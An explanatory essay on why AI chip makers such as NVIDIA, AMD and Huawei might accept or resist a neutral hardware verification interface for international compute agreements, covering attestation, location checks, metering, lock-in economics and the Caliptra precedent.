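# Why AI chip makers would accept or resist a neutral verification interface

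## What a neutral verification interface would ask of a chip maker

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The largest models need thousands of accelerators working together for months, and a handful of companies design nearly all of them, so the chips are a natural starting point for international agreements on AI. If the United States and China agreed to keep training runs below some size, each would want evidence about the other's data centres. A neutral verification interface would be a published, common way for any vendor's accelerators to give verifiers that evidence. No single vendor or state would control the specification or the keys. "Vendor" here means any company that designs accelerators, whether it sells them or uses them in its own cloud.

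No neutral verification interface exists, and no treaty that would call for one is in force. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Seven rely on on-site inspectors, and seven on a registry of chip locations. Only four call for verification mechanisms on the chip, and the same four also call for devices outside it. The comparison excludes commercial friction, but these mechanisms depend on the companies that design the chips.

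### What a verifier can learn from a chip

A verifier would want to know a chip's identity, its location and roughly how much it has computed. Identity is the easiest of these.

Every accelerator runs firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs the chip's components. The vendor signs each release by attaching a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but anyone with the matching public key can check. The chip or board also contains a root of trust, a part that holds secret keys and on which every later security check depends. Together, these let the chip produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the firmware it runs.

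Suppose an inspector in Vienna wants to check an accelerator in Texas. Her server makes up a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip. The chip computes a fingerprint of its firmware (engineers call it a measurement, and changing a single bit of the firmware changes it), puts the fingerprint next to the nonce, and signs both with a key that the root of trust protects. The inspector's server then makes several checks:

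- The nonce that came back is the one it sent, so nobody is replaying an answer recorded last month.
- A certificate from the vendor vouches for the signing key, and the vendor has not revoked that certificate.
- The fingerprint matches an entry on a list of known good firmware.

If all of this holds, she has a genuine chip of a known model running known firmware. NVIDIA's data-centre chips already support roughly this exchange, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes.

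However, the certificate and the list both come from the vendor. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the general model of attestation for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The model works for any processor design, but the manufacturer typically both vouches for the device and supplies the good fingerprints. An American inspector checking a Huawei chip, or a Chinese inspector checking an NVIDIA one, has an obvious reason to want more than the manufacturer's word. Under the model, a verifier can instead store the keys of individual chips and trust those directly, after checking with the manufacturer or analysing the device's security for itself. Birkholz and colleagues also observe that the evidence a device produces is often specific to its vendor, but the verdict on that evidence need not be.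 A neutral interface might therefore standardise only the verdicts at first and let each vendor keep its own evidence format, which would ask much less of chip makers.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that attestation does not show where a machine is. The usual proposal for verifying location is to time a chip's signed reply to a server. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel there and back, so a chip whose reply arrives after *t* milliseconds is at most 150*t* kilometres away. A ten-millisecond reply puts it within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using servers in several known places narrows the area. A slow reply does not show that the chip is far away, because anyone can add delay. The method also locates the signing key rather than the chip itself, so it fails if someone copies the key out. *Hardware-Level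 Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports an estimated cost of under $1 million over several years, with several dozen servers.

Measuring computation is much harder. According to Ansari, NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power. But NVIDIA built them for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware interfaces, so Ansari judges them the weakest of three metering designs against a determined cheat. A count of operations also doesn't show what the operations were for. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists other evidence that could support the count, including memory contents, network traffic and power draw; a cheat would have to falsify all of it consistently. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop proper on-chip metering, and another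 four years to deploy it widely. For now, a verifier could get a believable identity for a chip, a plausible location and a fairly unreliable measure of the computation it has done.

### Inside the chip or beside it

The verification hardware could be an on-die security block, which is circuitry the vendor builds into the accelerator, or a discrete module, which is a separate tamper-evident device fitted beside the accelerator.

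*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes an extreme version of the on-die design, in which thousands of small blocks are spread across the chip and each enables a piece of essential logic only if it has recently received authorisation. These blocks would take up little of the chip. By Ansari's figures, each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%. The vendor's time is a tighter constraint. Petrie and Aarne guess that it would take one to four years to get such changes into all the leading designs, and then another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older chips stop being useful for frontier work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the vendor starts serious work on the changes.

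A discrete module avoids much of that wait. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one detailed proposal, known as flexHEG. An open-source "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it, checking what goes in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure around both would wipe the secret keys if anyone broke in. A vendor could build the guarantee processor into the chip, or someone else could add it later, in a spare expansion slot or in place of the network card or the server's management module.

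*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares verification features built into the chip with a separate device. Features on the chip give the fullest view of what it computes. But the same silicon then has to do the work and check it, and hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture. In the paper's example, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Two governments could vet a simple separate device together, but it is hard to imagine them doing the same for a whole accelerator. However, the separate device relies on measurements taken from outside the chip, which gives a cheat more room to fool it.

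An on-die block requires the vendor to commit engineers, chip space and time in its release schedule. A module requires less, mostly documents, connections and some signals, but it still leaves the verifier dependent on the vendor.

### Why the vendor's consent matters

Modern accelerators use secure boot, which means that the chip starts only firmware carrying the vendor's signature. A verifier would therefore need the vendor to sign its code for reading the counters. Attackers do sometimes get past secure boot, for instance by disturbing the chip's power supply while it checks the signature. That may work for a researcher with one chip, but an agreement covering millions of chips couldn't rely on it, because their owners would have to leave them open to the same attack.

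The outside module also needs the vendor's cooperation, though a little later. The version in the expansion slot would read the accelerator's memory directly, which NVIDIA supports for other companies' devices. However, Petrie and Aarne point out that NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's data while the chip works on it, blocks these reads, so NVIDIA might have to modify the mode. This obstacle has since grown. In April 2025 the mode did not yet cover jobs spread over several GPUs, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that also encrypt the links between GPUs. A module tapping those links could not read the data unless the vendor's design gave it a key. Even on an unencrypted link, the vendor would have to explain what the signals mean and what normal ones look like.

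A verifier could partly work around an unwilling chip designer. A power meter on a rack doesn't need the designer's help, and one flexHEG prototype already works from power readings. Several manufacturers make the components on an accelerator board, so one of them might help if the chip's designer refuses. Large customers also have some say in what goes into their racks. Petrie and Aarne note that Amazon fits a different manufacturer's network card in its NVIDIA racks. A determined government could probably get a coarse reading in these ways, perhaps enough to notice a large undeclared workload, but checking a specific claim about a training run would be harder.

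### A ladder of requests

The requests a verifier could make are listed below from least to most demanding for the vendor. The order is based on how much work each request would take and how much secrecy and control the vendor would give up, not on measured costs.

1. Publish the specifications: message formats, connectors, the meaning of each field. Some of this exists already. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers network devices that attest under SPDM, a shared industry protocol, with a root of trust either inside the device or outside it.

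2. Supply reference measurements, the known good fingerprints from the inspector's list. NVIDIA runs a public service from which anyone can fetch them for its GPU and network products, according to the IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api*. This gives away very little, because a fingerprint does not reveal the code behind it. For the same reason the verifier learns very little about what the firmware does. One developer working through the process asked on NVIDIA's own forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

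3. Expose activity counters, and have the root of trust sign the readings so that the chip's owner cannot edit them on the way out. The counters exist on at least some chips; protecting them against the owner is the new work. This request also brings in the vendor's customers, since usage figures reveal something about their business.

4. Let outsiders inspect the firmware. The vendor now shares trade secrets, and possibly the whereabouts of its own bugs. There is a good deal to read. Petrie and Aarne cite reports of 10 to 40 small control processors on each NVIDIA GPU, some of them powering a unit with full access to everything on the chip. A small open-source security block would cut down the reading, at the cost of new hardware.

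5. Accept keys the vendor does not hold. In a mild form, a verification body gets a key that vouches for attestations, and the vendor stays in charge of updates. In the strong form, the chip rejects any update that outsiders have not also signed. The flexHEG proposal allows that power to lie with anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. A vendor in this position could not ship an urgent fix alone.

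6. Maintain all this for the life of the chip. Each firmware release would need new fingerprints, another inspection and another round of signatures, including releases for products the vendor no longer sells. Petrie and colleagues give an update every three months as an example, with the guarantee processor blocking any chip that misses one. Over five years that makes twenty rounds.

An agreement may not need the strong form of every request. Petrie and Aarne argue that if the parties only want to verify, it is enough that tampering with many devices would leave traces. Rules that the chip itself enforces require much more, including a way to disable the chip. Outside keys are most threatening to a vendor in this case.

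### The vendors and the sum they would do

NVIDIA is by far the largest vendor. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and a company-wide gross margin of 74.8%. NVIDIA assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China in its forecast for the following quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). AMD sells its Instinct accelerators to many of the same customers and is a distant second among American companies that sell chips on the open market. Huawei designs the Ascend line, the main Chinese alternative, and sells it mostly in China. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design accelerators mostly for their own clouds but also buy from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's sales to the largest cloud companies were $60.1 billion in the October quarter.

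Each of these companies would be comparing two futures, one in which it supports the interface and one in which it refuses. The difference in profit between them is the net gain:

G = M + P − E − R − T

- M is market access gained: profit on sales that the vendor could make only with the interface, for example in a country that would otherwise shut it out.
- P is expected penalties avoided, net of new liabilities. It can be negative, if supporting the interface exposes the vendor to more claims than it prevents.
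- E is engineering cost, including the years of upkeep.
- R is rents lost: the extra profit a vendor earns because its customers find it costly to leave, or because it sells a monitoring system of its own.
- T is sales lost to distrust, when customers suspect that the interface is a means of spying on them or switching off their chips.

All five terms use the same currency and cover the same years, and each effect is counted in only one term. A profit-seeking vendor accepts the interface when G is positive. The equation is an accounting identity, so it can't be used to predict anything until someone estimates the terms. Several of them depend on what governments and rivals do. For instance, if a state bars chips without the interface from its market, refusing becomes more expensive and M rises, even though the chip hasn't changed.

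The costs also grow with each request, while M may come all at once, when a government decides the evidence is good enough to let the chips in. A vendor could therefore sensibly publish its specifications and fingerprints, which costs little, and refuse further requests until access to a market depended on them.

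## Whether a common interface threatens customer lock-in

R, the rents lost, is a weaker reason for NVIDIA to refuse than it first appears. Sharing an interface with AMD and Huawei could weaken lock-in, the cost to customers of changing vendor, if it made the three companies' chips more interchangeable. Economists have modelled this kind of choice since the 1980s and mostly find that the largest firm resists, but their models concern products that share software or users. A verification interface would share evidence, which matters much less to a customer deciding whose chips to buy.

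### How lock-in earns money

Much of NVIDIA's lock-in comes from CUDA, a programming system that it released in 2007 and supports only on its own GPUs. CUDA includes a compiler, extensions to programming languages and a large library of routines for jobs such as multiplying matrices. Many AI developers never write CUDA code because they use PyTorch, a free framework that calls the vendor's routines and also has a version for AMD chips. A customer may therefore be able to move a standard model to another vendor's chips with few changes. The hand-tuned routines that make a large training run fast are harder to move, and the customer also has to redo its testing and its tools for managing the cluster.

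The links between chips add to the lock-in. NVLink, NVIDIA's proprietary connection between GPUs, lets the 72 GPUs in one of the company's large racks work on a model almost as a single machine. A customer changing vendors has to replace a whole rack at a time, including the switches and cables, because it can't swap AMD chips in for only some of the GPUs.

Suppose leaving would cost a customer S dollars in rewriting and retesting, and the customer is about to buy n chips. A rival with an equally good chip wins the order only if it undercuts the present vendor by more than S/n per chip, so the present vendor can charge up to S/n extra. If S is $20 million and the order is for 10,000 chips, that comes to $2,000 a chip. For 100,000 chips it is only $200. (These figures are invented.)

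The largest buyers are therefore probably the least locked in, per chip, and some of them also design accelerators. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA's other data-centre customers, including AI cloud companies and ordinary businesses, bought $47.5 billion of its products in the October 2026 quarter, up 195% in a year, while sales to the largest cloud companies grew by 71%. NVIDIA probably earns more from lock-in among these other customers. A neocloud, a company that specialises in renting out AI computing, has tenants who arrive with CUDA programs, so their switching costs add to its own.

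NVIDIA's profit from lock-in is hard to measure. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, NVIDIA had revenue of $57.0 billion and a gross margin of 73.4%, so its products cost about $15.2 billion to make. AMD reported a gross margin of 52% for the quarter to September 2025. At that margin, NVIDIA's products would have brought in $31.6 billion, about $25 billion less. But customers paid some of that difference for faster chips, and some because a shortage limited their choice. AMD's margin also covers chips for PCs and games consoles. The $25 billion is therefore better read as a rough ceiling on what NVIDIA earned from lock-in that quarter than as an estimate. NVIDIA's revenue has since doubled, although Mint reports that the company expects its margin to slip from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter.

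NVIDIA's market share depends on whether the total includes chips that cloud companies design for themselves. Among companies that sell chips, NVIDIA is far ahead. In autumn 2025, it reported $43.0 billion of data-centre computing revenue, excluding networking, while AMD reported $4.3 billion for its whole data-centre business, including ordinary server processors.

### What the compatibility models predict

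Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, built the model that most later work starts from. In it, a customer will pay for what the product is worth alone, plus an amount v(y) that rises with the number y of users in the same network. One of their examples is the personal computer: the more machines of a given type people own, the more software developers write for it. CUDA works in much the same way. If two vendors' products are incompatible, each vendor has its own network. If they are compatible, y is the sum of both. The price that vendor i can charge, after subtracting production cost, is

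p = A + v(y) − z

where A is what the keenest customer would pay for a product nobody else uses, and z is the total sales of both vendors. Each vendor chooses how much to sell, taking its rival's sales and the customers' expectations as given. In equilibrium the expectations turn out to be correct.

In this invented example, sales are in millions of chips and prices are in thousands of dollars. Each vendor's price is A + v minus the two vendors' total sales. Let A be 8, and let v be 4 for a network of 2 million chips, 10 for 8 million and 13 for 14 million, so each additional user adds less value. In one equilibrium with separate software, the larger vendor sells 8 million chips at a price of 8 + 10 − 10 = 8, and the smaller vendor sells 2 million at 8 + 4 − 10 = 2. If all software ran on both vendors' chips, each would sell 7 million at 8 + 13 − 14 = 7.

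| | Separate software | Shared software |
|---|---|---|
| Larger vendor's profit | $64 billion | $49 billion |
| Smaller vendor's profit | $4 billion | $49 billion |
| Customers' gain over what they pay | $50 billion | $98 billion |

The larger vendor loses $15 billion from compatibility and the smaller one gains $45 billion, before either pays the cost of achieving it. In the example, customers pay more for the larger vendor's chips because they expect other people to buy them, not because the chips are better. The same numbers also allow an equilibrium in which the two vendors split the market evenly without sharing software.

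Katz and Shapiro point out that the result then depends on whether one firm can act alone. A standard needs every participant's consent, so the larger vendor can veto it. If payments between vendors are possible, the smaller one could offer, say, $25 billion and leave both better off. A single firm can build an adapter without the others' consent. Their example is Honeywell, which in the 1960s wrote a program that let its computers run software written for IBM's. AMD does something similar with HIP, a set of tools that helps developers convert CUDA code. The larger firm may then spend money to block the adapter, and NVIDIA's licence for CUDA forbids some kinds of translation to other companies' chips.

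Simcoe and Watson (2019), in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*, treat this chase as a game. Each firm gets a benefit b from using the technology it prefers. If both firms use the same technology, the entrant gains c and the incumbent loses c. When b is larger than c, each firm stays with its own technology. When c is larger, the entrant keeps copying and the incumbent keeps moving away. With b = 1 and c = 2, their formula implies that the two firms match 62.5% of the time. Simcoe and Watson suggest testing whether an incumbent really dislikes compatibility by checking if it changes technology whenever a rival catches up. The test is hard to apply to CUDA because NVIDIA would keep adding features for new chips even if AMD stopped converting code.

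Besen and Farrell (1994), in *Choosing How to Compete*, note that firms may disagree about whether to battle to establish a standard or compete within one, and that either side may then get its way. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, showed that even when every firm prefers a new standard, all may stay with the old one because none is sure that the others would follow.

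### UALink, NVLink Fusion and CANN

Accelerator makers have behaved roughly as these models predict. In May 2024 AMD, Broadcom, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and others announced UALink, an open alternative to NVIDIA's NVLink. Amazon joined later that year. The first full specification, published in April 2025, supports systems of up to 1,024 accelerators. Most members are NVIDIA's rivals or largest customers, and several are both. *Avoiding market dominance* (Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington, 2009) finds that firms with similar numbers of existing users choose compatibility in order to expand the market, which is consistent with UALink forming without NVIDIA.

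But UALink's supporters have pursued different designs. Broadcom was missing from the group that incorporated in October 2024, and in 2025 it promoted its own way of linking accelerators over Ethernet, the standard used in most computer networks. AMD's Helios rack, announced for 2026, carries UALink messages over Ethernet switches. Simcoe and Watson would call this fragmentation, because the firms want a common standard but each has investments that make it favour a particular one. A neutral verification interface is likely to face the same problem, even among vendors who support the idea.

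NVIDIA responded by partly opening NVLink. In May 2025 it announced NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies connect their own processors to NVIDIA GPUs, or their own accelerators to NVIDIA's processors and switches. Every such system still contains something NVIDIA sells. In December 2025 Amazon said that Trainium4, a future generation of its accelerator, would support NVLink Fusion, even though Amazon sits on UALink's board.

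Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, call a platform vertically open if outsiders can make products that attach to it without the owner's permission, and horizontally open if rival platforms can use its software and accessories. CUDA is fairly open vertically, since anyone can write a program for it, but closed horizontally. NVLink Fusion lets more companies attach products, but only those NVIDIA licenses. It also admits some rival accelerators, which the simplest version of the theory wouldn't predict. Selling switches and processors perhaps compensates NVIDIA for the GPU sales it puts at risk by admitting rivals, like the side payment in Katz and Shapiro's model.

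Huawei has the smaller network and has gone further. CANN, the software layer between its Ascend chips and frameworks such as PyTorch, does much of what CUDA does for NVIDIA. In August 2025 Huawei announced that it would make CANN open source, and the following month it set a deadline of 31 December 2025. For the compiler and the virtual instruction set, an intermediate language between programs and the chip, it promised only open interfaces, not the full source code. Huawei has since put many of CANN's routines on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site.

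Huawei's publication of CANN is consistent with the theory but is weak evidence for it. Publishing CANN mainly lets outside developers fix and extend the software, and doesn't make a CUDA program run on an Ascend chip. American export controls had also left many Chinese customers needing an alternative to NVIDIA, which would have given Huawei a reason to recruit developers whatever the size of its network. The exception for the compiler fits another of Farrell and Simcoe's observations, that firms like to standardise the parts that complement their own technology and keep the parts where they have an edge.

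### What sharing evidence would change

In Katz and Shapiro's model, compatibility hurts the larger vendor because it merges the two networks. A verification interface would not merge them, because an AMD chip that signs its firmware fingerprint in the same format as an NVIDIA chip still can't run CUDA. In the worked example, the networks stay at 8 million and 2 million, and the profits stay at $64 billion and $4 billion, less the cost of building the interface. If that cost were $1 billion for each vendor, the larger would lose 1.6% of its profit and the smaller 25%. On cost alone, AMD or a start-up might have more reason to object than NVIDIA.

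NVIDIA's behaviour so far is consistent with this. It already publishes reference measurements and uses the shared SPDM protocol in its network devices. It also co-founded Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design, with AMD, Google and Microsoft, while keeping CUDA as closed as before.

The interface could still weaken lock-in indirectly, by making it easier to run chips from several vendors together. If an agreement required verification and each vendor had its own system, a customer adding a second vendor would have to install and staff a second system. If that cost $1 million, the customer in the earlier example would face a switching cost of $21 million instead of $20 million, and its present vendor could charge $2,100 extra per chip instead of $2,000. A common interface would prevent that $100 increase, but there would be no increase to prevent if the alternative were no verification at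 all. Either way, the interface would have little effect on what vendors already earn from lock-in, leaving aside what a vendor might earn by selling the verification system itself.

A common interface could also weaken lock-in by making chips' performance easier to compare. To compare computation across vendors, verifiers would need a common definition of an operation, and with activity counters they could see how much of a chip's advertised speed it reaches in real use. If two chips are both advertised at 1,000 trillion operations a second, but one regularly delivers 400 and the other 300, a buyer would want to know. But large buyers already test chips before ordering thousands of them, and the readings would go to verifiers, who would probably have to keep them secret. Publishing averages by model would help smaller buyers more. This might not hurt NVIDIA, since its mature software may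 well give it the better numbers.

The discrete module is a greater threat to lock-in because some versions would tap the links between chips, which requires details of NVLink. Publishing a specification detailed enough for any module maker would also help rivals build equipment that connects to NVLink. NVIDIA currently licenses that kind of access through NVLink Fusion. It could offer module makers a similar licence, but it would then control part of an interface that no vendor is supposed to control. A module that monitors only the network card or the power supply would avoid most of this problem, but the verifier would learn less.

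The remaining concern is that a common interface would set a precedent. Farrell and Simcoe mention two decisions that opened the American telephone network. In 1956 a court ruled in favour of the Hush-a-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep others in the room from overhearing. Twelve years later the regulator's Carterfone decision let customers connect other companies' devices electrically, and independent modems, fax machines and answering machines followed. The cup barely affected the telephone company's business, but the argument for allowing it turned out to apply to much more. The analogy is loose, since the company was a regulated monopoly and had banned such attachments outright. Still, a government that had made NVIDIA adopt a common format for evidence would find it easier to ask for a common format for something else.

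The expected loss from this could be significant even if the chance is slight. If a tenth of the $25 billion quarterly gap is lock-in rent, which is a guess, that rent comes to $10 billion a year. An interface that raised the yearly chance of losing it by one percentage point would cost NVIDIA an expected $100 million a year. This is probably the largest lock-in effect of a narrow interface, and it depends more on the wording of the agreement than on the engineering. An agreement could say that the interface covers only evidence and creates no duty to share programming tools or chip links. NVIDIA would also have a reason to join the committee that writes the specification, if only to keep it narrow. Farrell and Simcoe cite a claim that Ember, a networking start-up, joined several standards bodies to keep new standards away from its core technology.

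## What it would cost to open the firmware

The engineering cost, E, is probably small for NVIDIA if an agreement requires it to open only the part of the chip that produces the evidence, but it could be large if NVIDIA has to open all the firmware. The biggest costs would then be delays to new chips and exposed trade secrets, which E includes because no other term covers them. Vendors don't publish budgets for this kind of work, so several of the figures below are guesses.

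### Where a verifier has to trust NVIDIA today

NVIDIA documents little of how its GPUs produce an attestation. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed most of the process for the H100 by intercepting traffic between the chip and its drivers and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents.

NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU's fuses at the factory, and nobody can change the key afterwards. A verifier has to trust that NVIDIA kept no copy, because anyone with a copy could sign evidence for a chip that doesn't exist. To remove that need for trust, each chip would have to generate its own key in a way that outsiders could check.

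When the GPU starts, permanent code on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware, and several small processors then start in turn. On some boards, a separate root-of-trust chip made by Microchip repeats the first check. The GPU derives the key that signs attestations from a secret fused into the chip and fingerprints of the firmware, so altered firmware would produce a different key. To find out what the approved firmware does, outsiders would have to read the source code, compile it themselves and confirm that the result has the same fingerprint as the firmware on the chip.

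Next, the verifier checks a chain of five certificates. The lowest certifies the signing key, the next identifies the individual GPU, and two more NVIDIA certificates lead up to the company's self-signed root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false one. But NVIDIA could still certify a fake GPU, and a Chinese inspector couldn't tell. A neutral body could fix this by keeping its own list of the keys of chips that inspectors have physically seen, or by running a second root that certifies those keys.

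The verifier also relies on NVIDIA's servers for the revocation check and the reference measurements. NVIDIA could stop responding to requests, or the American government could order it to stop. NVIDIA could also see which certificates an inspector was checking. Letting a neutral body host copies of NVIDIA's signed revocation lists and reference measurements would solve both problems, although someone would still have to confirm which firmware the measurements correspond to.

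The copied lists and the second root need only servers and procedures, and could cover chips NVIDIA has already sold. Keys that the chip generates itself need new hardware. Reading the firmware needs no new hardware, but it is the change that exposes NVIDIA's secrets.

Vendors are already building something close to the second root. CHIPS Alliance (2026), a consortium for open chip designs, describes a specification from engineers at Google and AMD that lets data-centre operators and their tenants install identity certificates independent of the vendor's. The consortium expects the feature to enter version 1.5 of SPDM, the shared attestation protocol. A verification body could install its certificates the same way. The device would still use its original identity to prove that it is genuine when it enrols, so inspectors would probably want to be present at enrolment.

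### What a vendor would spend

Suppose a vendor assigned 100 engineers to the interface, at $500,000 a year each including overheads. Both numbers are invented. The total of $50 million a year would equal about an hour and a quarter of NVIDIA's gross profit in the October 2026 quarter, or about 0.3% of AMD's data-centre revenue at its autumn 2025 rate. It would be a real burden for a start-up. The $1 billion in the earlier worked example would pay for 2,000 engineer-years, which is probably too much for an interface that only shares evidence.

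Much of this work has to be repeated with every chip generation. Gu and colleagues found signs in NVIDIA's driver that Blackwell, the generation after the H100, can start one of its main control processors through a different security processor. A reviewer who understood the H100's start-up sequence would have to redo part of that analysis for Blackwell.

A delayed launch could easily cost more than the engineers' salaries. NVIDIA sold $20 billion of Vera Rubin, its newest generation, in the October 2026 quarter, or about $1.5 billion a week. If a verification feature delayed a product like that by a week, most customers would wait or buy NVIDIA's older chip. But if even 5% of that week's sales went to a rival, NVIDIA would lose about $58 million of gross profit, more than the 100 engineers cost in a year. A vendor therefore has good reason to ask for a long lead time and to resist any rule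 that lets an outside reviewer hold up a launch.

A vendor supports its firmware for as long as the chips are in use. If it has three generations in the field and updates each one every three months, reviewers would have to check 12 releases a year. If each review costs $200,000, which is a guess, the total is $2.4 million a year, a trivial amount for any of these companies. Urgent security fixes are a harder problem because they can't wait weeks for a reviewer. An agreement could let the vendor ship these fixes immediately and have them reviewed afterwards, with the verifier treating the affected chips as provisional until the review is done.

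Attestation formats that differ by vendor add to the upkeep, mostly for the verifier. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that supporting a platform takes ongoing work. Trustee, an open-source verifier, already treats two processor technologies, one from Intel and one from AMD, as four platforms, because Microsoft's cloud wraps the evidence differently. *TrustMee* proposes that each device name a small program for checking its evidence, and that the verifier run this program in an isolated environment. The vendor would maintain that one program instead of helping every verifier write its own. The paper tests the idea on Intel and AMD processors, not on accelerators, and the verifier still needs the vendor's endorsements. Inspectors would also have to read each program, since a malicious one could approve anything.

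The loss of trade secrets is the hardest cost to estimate. Firmware shows how a chip schedules work, manages power and recovers from faults, and it may contain support for unannounced products. It doesn't contain the circuit design or the CUDA libraries, which probably matter more to a competitor. Some evidence comes from February 2022, when a group called Lapsus$ stole a large cache of NVIDIA's files and claimed that it included firmware. NVIDIA's lead in data centres grew afterwards, although a rival couldn't legally have used stolen code and may never have looked at it. Firmware that NVIDIA published under an open licence would be more useful to AMD or Huawei than stolen code.

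Vendors also commonly license circuits for memory and network connections from specialist suppliers, along with the code that runs them, and the licences usually forbid publication. A vendor would have to renegotiate those licences, replace the code or leave it out of the disclosure. If it left the code out, the verifier would need assurance that the omitted code couldn't interfere with the counters or the keys.

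Chip space and performance matter much less. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, reports that the full design of Caliptra, an open root of trust, uses 1,640,145 logic gates. At the usual four transistors per gate, and ignoring memory, that is 6.6 million transistors, or less than 0.01% of the number in an H100. CHIPS Alliance claims that Caliptra has no measurable effect on a system's efficiency because it works only while a device is starting or updating. Reading activity counters during a training run would add a little more overhead.

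A discrete module uses board space, power and cooling. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with high-level backing. On a $30,000 accelerator, those increases would be $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000. The figures are for what buyers would tolerate, not what a module would cost to make.

### What vendors have already opened

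In 2022 NVIDIA began publishing its open kernel modules, the part of its driver that runs inside the server's operating system. The modules load closed firmware onto the GPU, and that firmware does much of the work of managing the chip. NVIDIA has also opened nvTrust, a set of tools for checking attestations. Gu and colleagues relied on both for their reconstruction, but they could not establish what most of the GPU's control registers do, including 1,042 register fields that still returned values to the host machine with NVIDIA's confidential computing mode switched on. NVIDIA could document the registers' functions without publishing any code.

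AMD has opened more on its server processors than on its accelerators. In 2023 it announced openSIL, an open-source library that prepares a processor to start an operating system, and said it would replace AMD's closed equivalent by about 2026. The same year it published source code for the firmware behind SEV, which encrypts the memory of virtual machines. Outsiders can read that code, but the processors still accept only versions that AMD has signed. AMD's Linux GPU driver is also open, but like NVIDIA's, it loads closed firmware. None of this would let a verifier inspect an Instinct accelerator, but the SEV release shows that a vendor can publish security firmware for a product it is still selling.

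OpenTitan goes further, with an open design for a complete security chip. TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow?* reports that the chip reached Dell Chromebooks after seven years of development and that Google plans to use it in data centres in 2026. OpenTitan also has a version that can be built into larger chips, and its roadmap adds hardware protection against memory errors and encryption meant to withstand quantum computers (OpenTitan, 2026). A vendor starting now could reuse much of this, as Caliptra does, and shouldn't need seven years.

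Caliptra is the closest precedent for a neutral verification interface because direct competitors run it together. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, and the CHIPS Alliance consortium announced in December 2022 that Caliptra had joined it (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). According to the slides in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), the four founders make up the technical committee, which decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote and controls the trademark. Blocking a change therefore takes two founders, so NVIDIA can't do it alone. Anyone may contribute to the design or build it into a chip. Intel and Marvell are now members of the consortium, and ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* also lists Futurewei, Huawei's American research company, though membership doesn't show that Futurewei has worked on Caliptra.

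The founders had a commercial reason to cooperate. Google and Microsoft buy chips from many suppliers and didn't want a different root of trust from each. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, which drew on conversations with engineers at the 2022 launch, predicted that the two companies would require the shared root of trust in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers they bought. If that was right, AMD and NVIDIA were partly responding to their largest customers. Few people choose a GPU for its root of trust, so chip makers also barely compete on the shared block.

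Adoption has been slow. Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* (2024) gave 2026 as the expected date for chips containing Caliptra, four years after its launch. CHIPS Alliance lists commitments for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server products, though ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* describes a new root of trust in AMD's 2026 server processor without naming Caliptra. Axiado advertises a server-management chip that includes Caliptra. Public confirmation for any particular AI accelerator is harder to find. A chip maker also needs drivers and protections beyond the open core to get through certification. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* describes a commercial Rambus product that adds them to an unmodified Caliptra core.

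Caliptra leaves most of the accelerator closed. In its basic form, the vendor's own start-up circuitry takes a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece of the other firmware and passes it to Caliptra to sign. A verifier can read all of the signing code but not the parts that produce the fingerprints. Newer versions reduce this gap by having Caliptra load the first piece of chip-specific firmware itself. The firmware that schedules work and counts operations is still the vendor's, and a limit on training would depend on those counts.

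### Whether openness helps attackers

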